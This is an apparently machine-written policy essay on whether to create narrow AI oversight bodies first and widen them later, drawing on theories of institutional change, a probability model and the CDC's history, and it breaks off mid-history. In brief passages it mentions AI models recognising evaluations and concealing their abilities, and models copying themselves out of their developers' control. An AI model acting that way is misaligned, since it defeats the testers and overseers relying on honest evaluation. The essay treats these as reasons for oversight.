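# Building narrow AI institutions first as a stepping stone to broad oversight

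## What it means to build narrow AI institutions first

A government that wants to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) can set up a body for one hazard, such as AI-aided hacking, or a body that covers every serious danger the technology may bring. Some people who want the broad body propose a narrow-first strategy. They would start with an institution for a hazard that already alarms legislators, then widen it, or build on it, until it also covers AI systems that act against their makers' intentions. The risk is that they may spend years of political effort on a body that, when it opens, does nothing about the danger they fear most.

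### Terms

A public body's mandate is what a law, order or treaty requires or allows it to do. A narrow institution's mandate covers one hazard or a short list of them. For example, in June 2026 President Donald Trump told three US agencies to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026).

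A general institution has a mandate to address a technology's serious risks, including ones nobody has listed. The European Union's AI Office comes close, because the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* defends such duties as a guard against unknown unknowns, dangers in a model that regulators would otherwise have no way to learn about. The article adds that the duty's effect depends entirely on how "serious incident" is defined, so even a general mandate has limits.

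Misuse means using AI to cause harm on purpose. An accident is unintended harm caused by a faulty system or a careless user. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. If its operators also cannot direct or stop it, the result is loss of control. Authors draw these lines in different places. For instance, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) classifies careless and accidental use as misuse.

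### Four links in a chain

For the strategy to pay off, four things have to happen in order.

1. Winning: advocates get a narrow body more easily than they would get a general one.
2. Survival: the body outlasts budget cuts, new governments and fading interest.
3. Broadening: its mandate or regular work takes in new hazards, or its staff, tools and contacts go to work on them without any change in the law (capacity transfer).
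4. Timing: the wider coverage arrives early enough to matter.

Each step depends on the one before, so the chances multiply. If each of the four steps has a 70 per cent chance of holding, all four will hold only about 24 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

A general-first strategy seeks a general institution from the start, which skips the broadening step but presumably has a lower chance of success. Narrow-first depends on the chance of winning a narrow body (*n*) and the chance that it then broadens (*b*), while general-first depends on the chance of winning a general body (*g*). If survival odds and timing are the same on both routes, narrow-first is more likely to produce general oversight only when *n* × *b* is larger than *g*. A narrow body that is twice as likely to be won therefore needs a better than even chance of broadening. This comparison leaves out the good that a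 narrow body does against its own hazard even if it never broadens, as well as crowding out, where a small measure lowers support for, or attention to, a larger one.

Advocates can also ask for both kinds of body at once, or for neither. ControlAI, a campaign group, asks US legislators for something close to the general version: an independent AI security and regulatory agency built from the government's existing AI institute. Barnett and Scher, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, cite the writer Adam Thierer for the case against any new body. Thierer would have government enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock's own proposal is harder to classify, since they would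 have governments spend almost without limit on expertise, information and flexible legal authority, but hold off on heavy rules until the need is clear.

An institution can be narrow in the hazards it covers or in the powers it holds. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the US government's AI testing centre take on new responsibilities "incrementally". The centre would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, misalignment and loss of control from the outset, while its powers would grow in stages. It would first get money, staff and classified computers, and later compulsory testing before release, but it would never get the right to block a release. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* also expands in phases, which run past 18 months, and includes tests for deception and power-seeking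 among the core functions. Plans like these don't depend on the list of hazards growing later, which is the gamble that defines narrow-first.

### Who has argued for it, and who against

Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, made the plainest case for starting narrow in January 2024, when he spoke to Billy Perrigo for TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*. He argued that legislators should begin with deepfakes because nearly everyone agrees that they are bad. He wanted liability for the whole supply chain, from the people who develop a deepfake system to the people who host it. He described artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with human-level ability across the board, as the same kind of problem. On that view, a legal tool made for deepfakes would fit AGI as well, but he offered no precedent for a law that had been extended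 this way. He was also calling for an international cap on the computing power used in AI experiments, so he was asking for narrow and broad regulation at the same time.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects existing structures to grow because they will "generate their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes". He says fear of cyber and biological weapons drove governments' first steps on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. But most of the growth he describes is in the institutions' powers. A duty to notify the government of a large training run becomes a risk assessment, and later perhaps a requirement for advance approval. He allows that the building may take years or decades. Eight months earlier, Leahy doubted that the world had ten years left to act. If both estimates are right,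 building these institutions could take longer than the time available.

Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, considers a related question about weak rules, which are not necessarily narrow. He argues that a modest standards body could settle who will oversee AI companies before stricter rules arrive, and that early rules might make politicians more open to later ones. But weak rules may also take effort that advocates could have put into strong ones, and may cause "regulation fatigue", the feeling that the existing rules are enough. His brief search of the literature was inconclusive. He supports weak rules but prefers strong ones, and notes that publicly supporting a weak bill has little downside when no stronger bill is competing with it.

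The strongest challenge is to the claim that narrow institutions are easier to win. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, recalls that policy experts told ControlAI to stick to "current issues" because politicians would not listen to talk of human extinction. ControlAI raised extinction anyway. It briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and 112 backed its campaign. If asking for broad oversight directly is no harder, there is no reason to start with narrow institutions. A commenter on the post counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112, and doubted that a signature shows much commitment. This objection is fair, because the signatures are decent evidence that lawmakers will listen but poor evidence that they will create an agency. The commenter was glad that ControlAI had dropped deepfakes as an issue, but thought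 that more support for Britain's AI Security Institute might still be better.

Winter and Bullock give a reason to doubt that narrow institutions will broaden. Regulatory regimes are "stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect", so a government may struggle to change course after its first choice. They also warn that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years, which is a reason to start building something early. Putting the pieces in place in the wrong order can also do harm. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to OpenAI's blueprint because Congress could quickly override state AI laws, while the federal testing meant to replace them would take years to build, leaving neither working in the meantime.

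Other writers favour targeted measures for their own sake, and their arguments don't depend on narrow laws later expanding. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, urged supporters of AI safety to accept a New York bill on catastrophic risks because no better option was available. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, want lawmakers to specify the harm and the actor precisely, and complain that the media group deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI together as "AI legislation".

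### Where the strategy is only an inference

Few people have explicitly set out the whole path from narrow AI institutions to broad oversight. Observers often infer a narrow-first strategy by guessing at groups' motives from what they did.

In 2024, for example, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of frontier models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, Romney called the plan a "starting point for discussion". He meant discussion of what Congress should do about AI, and none of the four spoke of widening the oversight body later. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, their later bill dealt "exclusively"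 with a similar list of threats and would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

Safety advocates welcomed these proposals. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* praised an office with 50 technical experts who would check models for safeguards against misuse. This praise does not prove that the center planned to widen the office's scope, though its staff may have hoped the office would grow. MIRI (2024) was more explicit in a letter to Romney, calling the framework "an excellent first step" and asking the senators to add the risks of models acting on their own. Because MIRI asked for a wider scope before any law existed, its position is nearer to general-first.

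ControlAI's deepfake campaign also invites guesses about its motive. One critic commenting on Alfour's post supposed that its real purpose was to slow AI down, whereas Alfour says ControlAI ran short campaigns, including the one on deepfakes, to get its funding going. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary US cyber tests could become a foundation for more substantial oversight, but this is a law firm's forecast for its clients, not evidence that the order's drafters planned it.

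### Why a misuse test can miss misalignment

An office that tests for bioweapons help may not be able to simply add misalignment to its checklist, and MIRI's letter explains why. In a misuse test, experts identify the most dangerous actions in a field, such as finding a software vulnerability or planning a biological weapon. Testers then check whether the model, alone or with a non-expert using it, can carry them out. This measures what the model can help a person do. A misalignment test has to establish the full range of what the model can do, and then what it will do when nobody has asked for harm.

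The two overlap while models are weak. A model that cannot break into a network for a user, even when testers draw out its full ability, cannot do so for its own purposes either, so a cyber test can rule out some misalignment dangers. Once a model can break in, the test does not show whether it is inclined to. Inclinations are hard to test because, as Dickens notes, models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them.

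The right time for testing differs too. Criminals can misuse a model only after they get access to it, so testing before release is early enough. But a misaligned model can do harm during training or inside the company, so MIRI wants evaluations from training onward. An office with authority only over releases would act too late. Safeguards against malicious users also do little about misalignment, which MIRI stresses can be dangerous even when the user is well-meaning and well-informed.

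Misuse testing is still immature. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that even cyber and weapons capabilities lack agreed test methods, and MIRI adds that nobody knows how to measure whether a tester has drawn out everything a model can do. An institution that learned to measure this for bioweapons would have solved part of the same problem for misalignment.

### What would carry over

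Access to models is what most clearly carries over from narrow institutions to broad oversight. Any evaluator needs it, and some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The Federation of American Scientists cites other researchers' suggestion that a facility for testing frontier models would need only 128 to 512 top-end chips, and warns that it would also need protection against hostile states. Testers could use the same facility to study any hazard. Security against theft carries over in part. MIRI expects that measures to stop outsiders from stealing a model will, at first, also help stop the model from copying itself out, but it wants stricter measures prepared well in advance.

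Staff carry over less well to a broader institution. In the Federation's plan, 25 to 35 per cent of the centre's staff are security staff who assess misuse and weaponisation, and 40 to 60 per cent are technical researchers, whose work includes alignment and the inner workings of models. A body that started with only the security staff would have to hire much of the rest.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a compulsory incident-reporting system to alert a government agency to AI threats after a model's release. The system could cover misaligned behaviour if the legal definition of an incident includes it. OpenAI's version of the definition includes "dangerous model behavior" as well as stolen weights.

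Capacity built for broad oversight can also help with narrow hazards. Barnett and Scher argue that the means to monitor and halt AI development, which they want because of the risk of losing control of AI, would also help against terrorism. Shared tools are therefore a reason to build capacity early, but not a particular reason to start with the narrow hazard.

### Why success stories cannot settle it

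Narrow bodies that take on one hazard after another end up large and well known, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did after its start in wartime malaria control, while those that keep their first task or close leave fewer traces. People who pick examples from memory therefore pick too many that broadened, an error called selection on the outcome. Suppose 10 of 100 narrow bodies broadened, and people remember nine of those 10 but only nine of the other 90. Half of the bodies they remember broadened, which is five times the true rate.

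It also helps to collect failures, and *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, sorts historical case studies into failed and successful attempts to start governing a technology. But one success and one failure are not enough to estimate a success rate. Dickens can think of some weak rules that strong ones followed and others that led nowhere, but adds that where strong rules did follow, a change in public attitudes may have produced both.

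Each kind of evidence therefore covers only part of the chain. Theories of institutional change suggest the conditions under which a body survives and broadens, but not how often those conditions hold. The history of a single agency can show how broadening happened and how long it took. Estimating how often bodies survive and broaden requires counts across many organisations, including those that were abolished, and the counts are useful only as far as those organisations resemble an AI regulator. Experiments on public support can test whether a small measure makes people less willing to back a larger one, which matters for the politics of broadening, although a legislature may not behave like a survey sample. The record of AI institutions is the most direct evidence on winning, but it covers only a few years, which is too short for a firm conclusion about survival. Timing depends on how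 fast AI itself advances, which no institutional record contains.

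## The arguments for and against, and the theories of institutional change behind them

Political scientists developed their theories of how public bodies grow by studying American federal agencies, European trade communities and pension schemes, so the theories apply to AI only where the same mechanism is at work. Most of them concern broadening, the third link in the narrow-first chain, and some of the mechanisms support arguments both for and against starting narrow.

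### Small steps

Charles Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) is the classic defence of starting small. Lindblom, an American political economist, imagined an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. The textbook method would be to list every value at stake (full employment, reasonable profits, the safety of small savings, no stock market crash), rank them, and score every possible policy against the ranking. Lindblom thought this works only for very simple problems. For complicated ones, officials compare a few options that differ slightly from what they already do, try one, and then compare again.

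One attraction of this approach for someone who wants AI oversight is that people with different values can agree on a measure without agreeing on the reason for it. Lindblom's example was old-age insurance, which liberals in Congress wanted as welfare and conservatives wanted because it might reduce union demands for private pensions. A test of whether AI models help people build biological weapons could likewise get votes from one legislator who worries about terrorists and another who worries about AI itself.

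Officials also learn from taking small steps. Travelwest's *Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, a short summary of Lindblom's idea, stresses that an official knows the past sequence of steps in a way that outsiders don't. An office that had run hacking tests for three years would know which companies hand over their models late and how much a result changes when testers try harder, both of which a general regulator would want to know.

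But trial and error works only if people notice errors while they can still correct them. Hacking produces many such errors, though loss of control might not, because the first unmistakable error could be irreversible, and good results on misuse tests might give no warning of it. Lindblom conceded a different weakness, that policymakers who consider only options close to current policy can overlook an excellent one because no earlier step pointed towards it.

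A small success may also reduce the pressure for a larger one. Legislators who have passed an AI bill can tell voters that they have dealt with AI. Allies who joined the campaign because of bioweapons may stop campaigning once they get the rules they wanted. Dickens's "regulation fatigue" is a version of this worry.

Yet a win can also build a coalition, not only dissolve one. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, points out that collective action in politics often takes a lot of resources to start, and that people put effort into a cause when they expect many others to do the same. A first law could supply those initial resources and show waverers that the effort isn't hopeless. The theory doesn't settle which effect is larger, so experiments on crowding out are useful.

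### Spillover, and Haas's doubts about it

Lindblom's officials choose each next step, whereas in the political scientist Ernst Haas's theory the first step more or less forces the next one. *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies* (Rosamond, 2005) traces the idea to Haas's work in the late 1950s on the European Coal and Steel Community. Haas thought that integrating one sector "begets its own impetus toward extension to the entire economy", a process he called spillover. Civil servants with no particular enthusiasm for Europe kept finding that they had to harmonise other policies before the shared sector would work. Interest groups then turned towards the new institutions, which looked able to supply what they wanted.

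A misuse-testing office could well run into something similar. To find out whether a model can help a hacker, testers need the model to show its full ability. If the model recognised the test and held back, the result would be worthless. To finish their work on misuse, the testers would therefore have to find out whether models conceal what they can do, which is a question about misalignment.

A deepfake office has no such problem, because its staff can trace who made and who hosted a fake video without learning anything about how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to cause harm. If advocates are counting on spillover, the choice of first hazard matters a great deal, and deepfakes look like a poor choice.

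Haas and his colleague Leon Lindberg at first thought spillover was irreversible. Their theory, neofunctionalism, was in its prime only until the mid-1960s, according to *Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009). Then the French president Charles de Gaulle pulled the European Communities back towards bargaining between governments. Rosamond recounts that Haas responded in a new preface in 1968, in which he regretted having set national feeling aside and noted that the Communities had begun without any "dramatic actors" like de Gaulle. Haas also accepted that European societies had been changing independently of integration, and that these changes could push it forwards or back.

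Spillover had also hardly appeared outside Europe, and in 1971 Haas acknowledged that it might be peculiar to Europe. He saw a tension within the theory too. Officials were supposed to advance integration by muddling through on short-run interests, but spillover was supposed to turn integration into a matter of open political conflict, where muddling through no longer works. By 1975 he blamed much of the disappointment on "not allowing for the possibility that actors' motives change".

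Rosamond thinks it is a mistake to read that last essay as Haas abandoning the theory, and he has a point, since Haas went on defending a conditional version of it. In that version, spillover requires industrialised economies, strong interest groups and parties, and elites who compete under democratic rules. Other scholars added that the economies must already depend on each other.

So the remaining claim is that an institution's work spreads from one task to a related one when the first can't succeed without the second and organised groups want the expansion. Misuse testing may meet the first condition. The second is more doubtful, because the best-organised groups around an AI office would be the companies it tests, and they may not want it to expand. Under OpenAI's plan, for example, the testing centre could never block a release.

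### What the agency's own staff want

Both theories so far treat an agency's staff as responding to problems as they come up. Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a study of American federal agencies between 1862 and 1928, gives them a much more active part. As Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron* (2012) summarises his findings, the ideas for the parcel post, the Food and Drug Act and the agricultural extension service came from mid-level bureau chiefs, not from interest groups or political leaders. The chiefs often got these measures through an indifferent or hostile Congress. They had earned reputations for effectiveness, sound analysis and public spirit, and had built ties with groups as different as farmers, academics and businesses.

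Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held across many audiences. On this account, an AI office whose hacking tests had caught real flaws could become the body that companies, security researchers and legislators trust. They might then listen if its director proposed tests for loss of control. However, the bureau chiefs Carpenter studied built their programmes slowly, so timing is this route's main weakness.

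James Q. Wilson's book *Bureaucracy* (1989) is a warning that the director may not want the extra work. The policy consultant davekasten, who reviewed it, takes its real point to be that bureaucracies want to keep doing what they already do, even when that means passing up power. Wilson's cases are striking:

- The staff of the Social Security Administration were proud of getting pension cheques out on time. When Congress gave them disability benefits, which meant judging whether each applicant was truly disabled, deadlines slipped and morale collapsed.
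- The FBI did not want money for narcotics work, because nobody can solve drug trafficking the way an agent solves a kidnapping.
- Workplace safety inspectors preferred to write up clear but minor safety violations, and neglected health hazards that mattered more and were harder to measure.
- The Agriculture Department tried to give away food stamps, which made up two thirds of its budget.

The two accounts can be reconciled, because autonomy includes the freedom to refuse a task as well as the freedom to take one on. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) describes Wilson's executives as guarding their organisation's turf and seeking to preserve its autonomy. An institution known for excellent hacking tests has good reason not to risk that reputation on less clear-cut work. Its choice seems to depend on whether the new task resembles the work that its staff are already good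 at.

The safety inspectors are the worrying comparison for AI. A test can show fairly clearly whether a model broke into a network, but not whether it would pursue aims of its own in a situation nobody has tried. So a security office with misalignment in its mandate could still spend nearly all its time on hacking.

Wilson's cases show that a wider mandate can produce bad work for years, but they don't show that broadening fails. Congress did put the Social Security Administration in charge of disability benefits, whatever the staff thought. Hiring is one remedy for the bad work, and the Federation of American Scientists' staffing plan would, from the start, hire people who want the harder job.

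davekasten leans towards another remedy. One of the review's examples of a new government job is preparing for threats from superintelligent programs, and for jobs of that kind new agencies that want them may do better than old ones that don't. But Congress may resist creating an agency even more than an old agency resists a new mission, and davekasten admits to being stuck there. If the suggestion is right, advocates who won a narrow body would still face a second founding campaign, which is most of what they had hoped to avoid.

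### Supporters and lock-in

Pierson describes how institutions and policies lead people and organisations to invest in specialised skills, deepen their relationships with each other and even take on new identities. All of this makes the existing arrangement more attractive relative to hypothetical alternatives. If an AI testing office were set up, contractors would soon be building its tests, company teams would be preparing models for them, and university groups would depend on its grants. These people would fight a proposal to abolish the office, so the mechanism helps it survive.

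The same investments make it hard to change course. Pierson uses "path dependence" strictly, for processes in which each step along a path makes another step along it more likely. He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the second is two in three, and after two reds it is three in four. As the urn fills, the proportion of red balls settles down. It could settle at almost any value, and the first few draws have most of the influence, because one more ball barely changes the mix once the urn holds a thousand.

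He argues that politics is worse than business in this respect. A firm with a bad product loses customers to its rivals, but a public body usually has no rivals. Politicians also have short time horizons, and the rules for changing laws favour existing arrangements. An early choice that looked harmless, such as making tests voluntary or keeping the results classified, may therefore last.

How far path dependence counts against narrow-first depends on what gets locked in. Path dependence makes it hard to switch from one path to another, but broadening usually adds to what is there. The contractors who build hacking tests lose nothing when the office also starts testing for loss of control, unless the two kinds of test compete for one budget. If the habit of handing models to the government before release becomes entrenched, a general regulator would benefit from it. The objection is much stronger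 where the later body would have to undo something. For example, companies that had organised their whole release process around voluntary tests would have a lot to lose from compulsory ones.

### Limits that opponents write in

Some of an institution's early weaknesses are deliberate. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that people who cannot stop a new agency will try to cripple it. Wikisum's *Moe*, an archived set of graduate students' notes on his chapter, lists what these opponents ask for: rights to appeal and delay decisions, openings for politicians to interfere, and a requirement that the agency back its decisions with "objective" assessments of their consequences.

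The agency's supporters also damage it. They know that a hostile government may follow, so they bind the agency with rigid, detailed rules that they would never choose on technical grounds. America's workplace safety agency ended up with awkward action-forcing rules because of the unions and a fragmented structure because of business. Moe considered the choices made at an agency's founding "normally far more enduring, and consequential" than any later ones.

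Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), explains why the fight is so bitter. People can decline to sign a business contract they dislike, but those who lose a vote in a legislature have to live under the result, which gives them a strong reason to weaken what they can't prevent.

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found a gap in this argument. Protections written by an agency's supporters who fear losing power offer little security, because the next majority can repeal them. Changes of party control do sharply raise the rate at which American agencies close. Even so, among agencies created between 1946 and 1997, those that Congress had shielded from the president, for example with fixed terms for their heads or very specific statutes, lasted significantly longer than the rest. Lewis attributes this to their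 policies staying closer to what Congress wants.

This creates a trade-off for the narrow-first strategy. A statute that spells out four hazards in detail is hard for a hostile president to weaken, but it is also hard for the office's own staff to stretch, which may make broad oversight harder to reach.

In at least one famous case, a body outgrew the limits its founders set. Mahoney and Thelen retell Robert Lieberman's history of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*. The provision that created the commission in 1964 nearly failed, and the compromise that passed was extremely weak, more or less by design. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, judges read the law broadly, and the United States ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

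An AI office would likewise need a somewhat ambiguous statute, outside groups able to sue, and receptive judges. Voluntary tests are a bad starting point because if a company breaks no rule, nobody has a case to bring.

Moe's argument also applies to a general body, perhaps with more force, because companies would have more at stake and would fight harder over its design. It is an argument against starting narrow in particular only where the limits in the founding law are what prevent the institution's remit from being widened later.

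### Layering, conversion and drift

A narrow institution can broaden, or fail to broaden, in more than one way. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in *Beyond Continuity*, sorted gradual institutional change into types, and Mahoney and Thelen define four of them.

Layering means adding new rules on top of or alongside old ones. Conservatives in Europe could not dismantle public pensions, so they added voluntary private schemes next to them and hoped the balance would shift toward the private schemes over time. For an AI body, a legislature would leave the hacking tests as they are and add a section requiring tests for loss of control.

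Conversion means that the rules stay the same but people use them for a new purpose. For example, new leaders gradually turned the YMCA from a mainly religious organisation into a community one. In an AI body, conversion would mean that staff with a mandate for "cyber threats from AI" decide the phrase covers a model that breaks into a network without being instructed to.

Drift happens when rules stay the same but their effect changes because the world has changed. For example, Japan's ruling party kept old electoral districts as people moved to the cities, so rural votes came to count for more. An AI body's mandate would become fixed in this way if the law kept requiring tests of what a model can help a criminal do while the main danger became what models do without being asked. In displacement, the fourth type, a new institution replaces the old one, as when a general regulator takes over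 and the narrow office closes.

According to Mahoney and Thelen, which of these happens depends on how easily opponents can block change and how much freedom officials have to interpret their rules.

| | Little room to interpret | Much room to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents can easily block change | Layering | Drift |
| Opponents can hardly block change | Displacement | Conversion |

The United States belongs in the top row because a bill can die at many points in Congress. An AI office there would most likely grow by amendment if its statute were tight, and might not grow at all if its statute were loose. Conversion should be easier in a parliamentary system, where a majority government faces fewer obstacles. The equal employment commission doesn't fit the table very well, since its officials and the courts converted a weak law despite the country's many veto points, so the table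 is better read as a set of tendencies.

Capoccia argues that incumbents may also use an institution's own rules to channel, delay or prevent gradual change. Drift can happen more easily than the other three kinds of change because it doesn't require anyone to act. Layering requires a vote and conversion a determined official, but drift requires only that a technology move faster than its regulators, and AI is an extreme case.

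### The candour objection

A campaign for a narrow body whose backers want a broad one can look like a Trojan horse. A legislator who votes for a deepfake bill and later learns that its backers meant it as the first step towards a licensing regime for all advanced AI has reason to distrust their next bill, and perhaps the evidence they presented for the first. Critics can also object on ethical grounds that people who vote on a law are entitled to know what its promoters intend it for.

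Suspicion can arise even when campaigners conceal nothing, as it did over ControlAI's deepfake campaign. It could damage the new body as well as the campaigners. Carpenter and Krause include intentions in their definition of reputation, so an office that companies regard as a front for something else would start without the trust that let Carpenter's bureau chiefs expand.

Advocates can answer this by stating their larger aim openly. Leahy did so in his TIME interview, and the founders of the coal and steel community publicly called it a first step towards a European federation. Advocates can say that a bill is worth passing even if nothing follows it, and that they will ask for more later. They could also write this aim into the law, with a clause requiring the office to report every two years on AI dangers outside its list.

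If advocates are open about wanting general oversight later, opponents will, by Moe's reasoning, write limits into the narrow bill to prevent it, for instance a sentence that forbids the office to test for anything not on the list. Some legislators who would have backed the narrow bill will also drop out, and how many depends on how unpopular the wider aim is. If legislators don't mind the wider aim, openness will lose few votes, but then advocates could probably have asked for the general body directly. An honest narrow-first campaign is therefore most useful with legislators who accept general oversight as a later possibility but won't vote for it yet. That position is common enough in politics that there may be more than a few of them.

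Secrecy is hardly available anyway. Leahy's interview and MIRI's letter to Romney are public, and any opponent's staff can find them in an afternoon.

### A worked example

Much of this disagreement comes down to the size of a few probabilities. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose advocates who seek only a general body have a 10 per cent chance of getting one. If they seek a narrow body first, they have a 60 per cent chance of getting it, and it then has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. If it survives, it widens into a general body in time with probability *w*. A narrow body that closes or never widens relieves the pressure for anything larger, so the chance of a general body by another route falls to 5 per cent. If advocates fail to get the narrow body, that chance stays at 10 per cent.

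| What happens | Chance of this | Chance of a general body if so | Adds, if *w* = 25% | Adds, if *w* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow body created, survives and widens | 0.6 × 0.8 × *w* = 0.48*w* | 100% | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Narrow body created but does not widen | 0.6 − 0.48*w* | 5% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Narrow body never created | 0.4 | 10% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Total | | | 18.4% | 9.3% |

Compared with asking for the general body directly, narrow-first nearly doubles the chance of general oversight when *w* is 25 per cent, but does slightly worse when *w* is 5 per cent. The three rows add up to 0.48*w* + 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.48*w*) + 0.04, which simplifies to 0.07 + 0.456*w*. This equals the direct route's 0.10 when *w* is 0.03 ÷ 0.456, so narrow-first does better if the chance of widening is above about 6.6 per cent, or one in fifteen.

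If a narrow body that fails to widen makes the other route impossible, the middle row adds nothing. The total is then 0.04 + 0.48*w*, and the break-even value of *w* rises to 12.5 per cent.

A general formula shows what drives these results. Write *g* for the chance of winning a general body directly, *c* for the chance that remains after a narrow body fails to widen, and *s* for the chance of survival. The break-even is then

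*w* = (*g* − *c*) ÷ (*s* × (1 − *c*)).

The 60 per cent chance of winning the narrow body does not affect which strategy is better. Advocates who fail to win it are back where they started, so a higher chance only makes the difference between the two strategies larger. This is surprising because much of the case for narrow-first rests on narrow bodies being easy to win.

This holds only if a failed campaign does not reduce the chance of creating a general body later. If failure at any stage ended that chance, only the first row would apply, and *w* would have to reach 20.8 per cent (0.10 ÷ 0.48). But if a stuck narrow body did no harm to the other route, *c* would equal *g* and any chance of widening would favour narrow-first, so crowding out is the only argument against the strategy in this model.

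The 80 per cent survival figure may be too high. Lewis reports that close to 60 per cent of the American agencies created since 1946 had closed, so about 40 per cent survived. Using 40 per cent doubles both break-evens, to 13.2 and 25 per cent. But those closures are spread over about half a century, and an AI office might need to last only ten years, so 40 per cent is probably too low.

The example also assumes that all general bodies are equally good, which Moe would dispute, and it leaves out any benefit from a narrow body's work on the hazard it was set up to address.

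The chance of widening, *w*, also depends on how soon general oversight would come too late to help. Suppose a surviving narrow body takes two years to set up and then has a 3 per cent chance of widening each year. If the deadline is ten years away, the body has eight years in which to widen, and *w* is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22 per cent. If the deadline is three years away, it has one year, and *w* is 3 per cent. The time until the deadline has fallen to less than a third of what it was, and *w* to about a seventh.

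A deadline also hurts the direct route. If the 10 per cent and 5 per cent chances build up evenly over ten years, a five-year deadline halves both and lowers the break-even.

| Deadline | Years left to widen | *w* | Break-even *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8 | 21.6% | 6.6% |
| 5 years | 3 | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| 3 years | 1 | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| 2 years | 0 | 0% | 1.3% |

With ten years until the deadline, *w* is more than three times the required value. The margin shrinks as the deadline approaches because the narrow route needs two things to happen in sequence. It reaches zero at about two and a half years. With only two years, the office has just opened when the deadline arrives, and its only effect on general oversight has been to make the other route less likely.

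## The CDC: from wartime malaria control to general public health

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began as a wartime office that killed mosquitoes around army camps, and now works on Ebola, cancer and lead poisoning, among other things. It is probably the best precedent for a narrow-first strategy, even allowing for the fact that people remember it because it grew. However, Congress had granted the general legal powers before the agency existed, which makes the precedent weaker than it looks.

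### Mosquitoes, then rats

In 1942 the US Public Health Service set up an office called Malaria Control in War Areas. Malaria had hit American troops hard in the First World War. The South, where the disease was still endemic, now had 600 military bases and more than 1,000 essential war plants, according to Thacker, Sencer and Jaffe in *Centers for Disease Control* (2017), a history by three CDC insiders. Most of the work was mosquito control, so engineers and entomologists dominated the office. Its crews drained breeding grounds and treated standing water with diesel oil and insecticide, and from 1943 they had DDT.

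During the war, the office was already expanding beyond malaria. It took on dengue, which mosquitoes also carry, and murine typhus, which spreads through rats and their fleas, and it began to protect civilians. Most of this work used skills the office already had, since crews that sprayed swamps could learn to dust rat runs. A bigger departure, and the one that turned out to matter most, came when its laboratory staff began helping states investigate epidemics, which had previously been the National Institute of Health's job.

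The office was due to close when the war ended, Little recounts for History.com, until Joseph Mountin intervened. Mountin, a physician who ran the Public Health Service's Bureau of State Services, wanted a centre that would help the states with infectious disease in general. In his *USPHS Letter* of 27 May 1946, Surgeon General Thomas Parran told the officer in charge that the office would become the Communicable Disease Center. It opened under that name on 1 July.

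The CDC started with fewer than 400 people on one floor of an Atlanta office building and a first budget of $1.2 million, according to a short history that Elizabeth Etheridge adapted from her book *Sentinel for Health* for the agency's fiftieth anniversary (CDC, 1996). Most of the staff were engineers and entomologists who had worked for the malaria office until the day before.

### A mandate that was already broad on paper

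The new center's official remit was broader than malaria from the start. *Development of Communicable Disease Center* (1946), an article in the center's own bulletin, gave its purpose as "the field investigation and control of communicable diseases". Mountin reminded his staff that they were responsible for all communicable diseases except tuberculosis and venereal disease, which had separate units in Washington. The narrow institution was therefore the wartime office, which lasted four years.

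In practice the center's staff still spent much of their time on insects. In its bulletin for the last quarter of 1946, CDC (1946) reported spraying houses against malaria in 274 counties and fighting typhus in 130. It also described a dysentery project in Texas testing whether killing flies would reduce diarrhoea, and a study of which insects might carry encephalitis on the West Coast. Insect control worked, and the staff were looking for other diseases to use it on. They had good reason, since they expected the "virtual liquidation" of the original war programme within a year.

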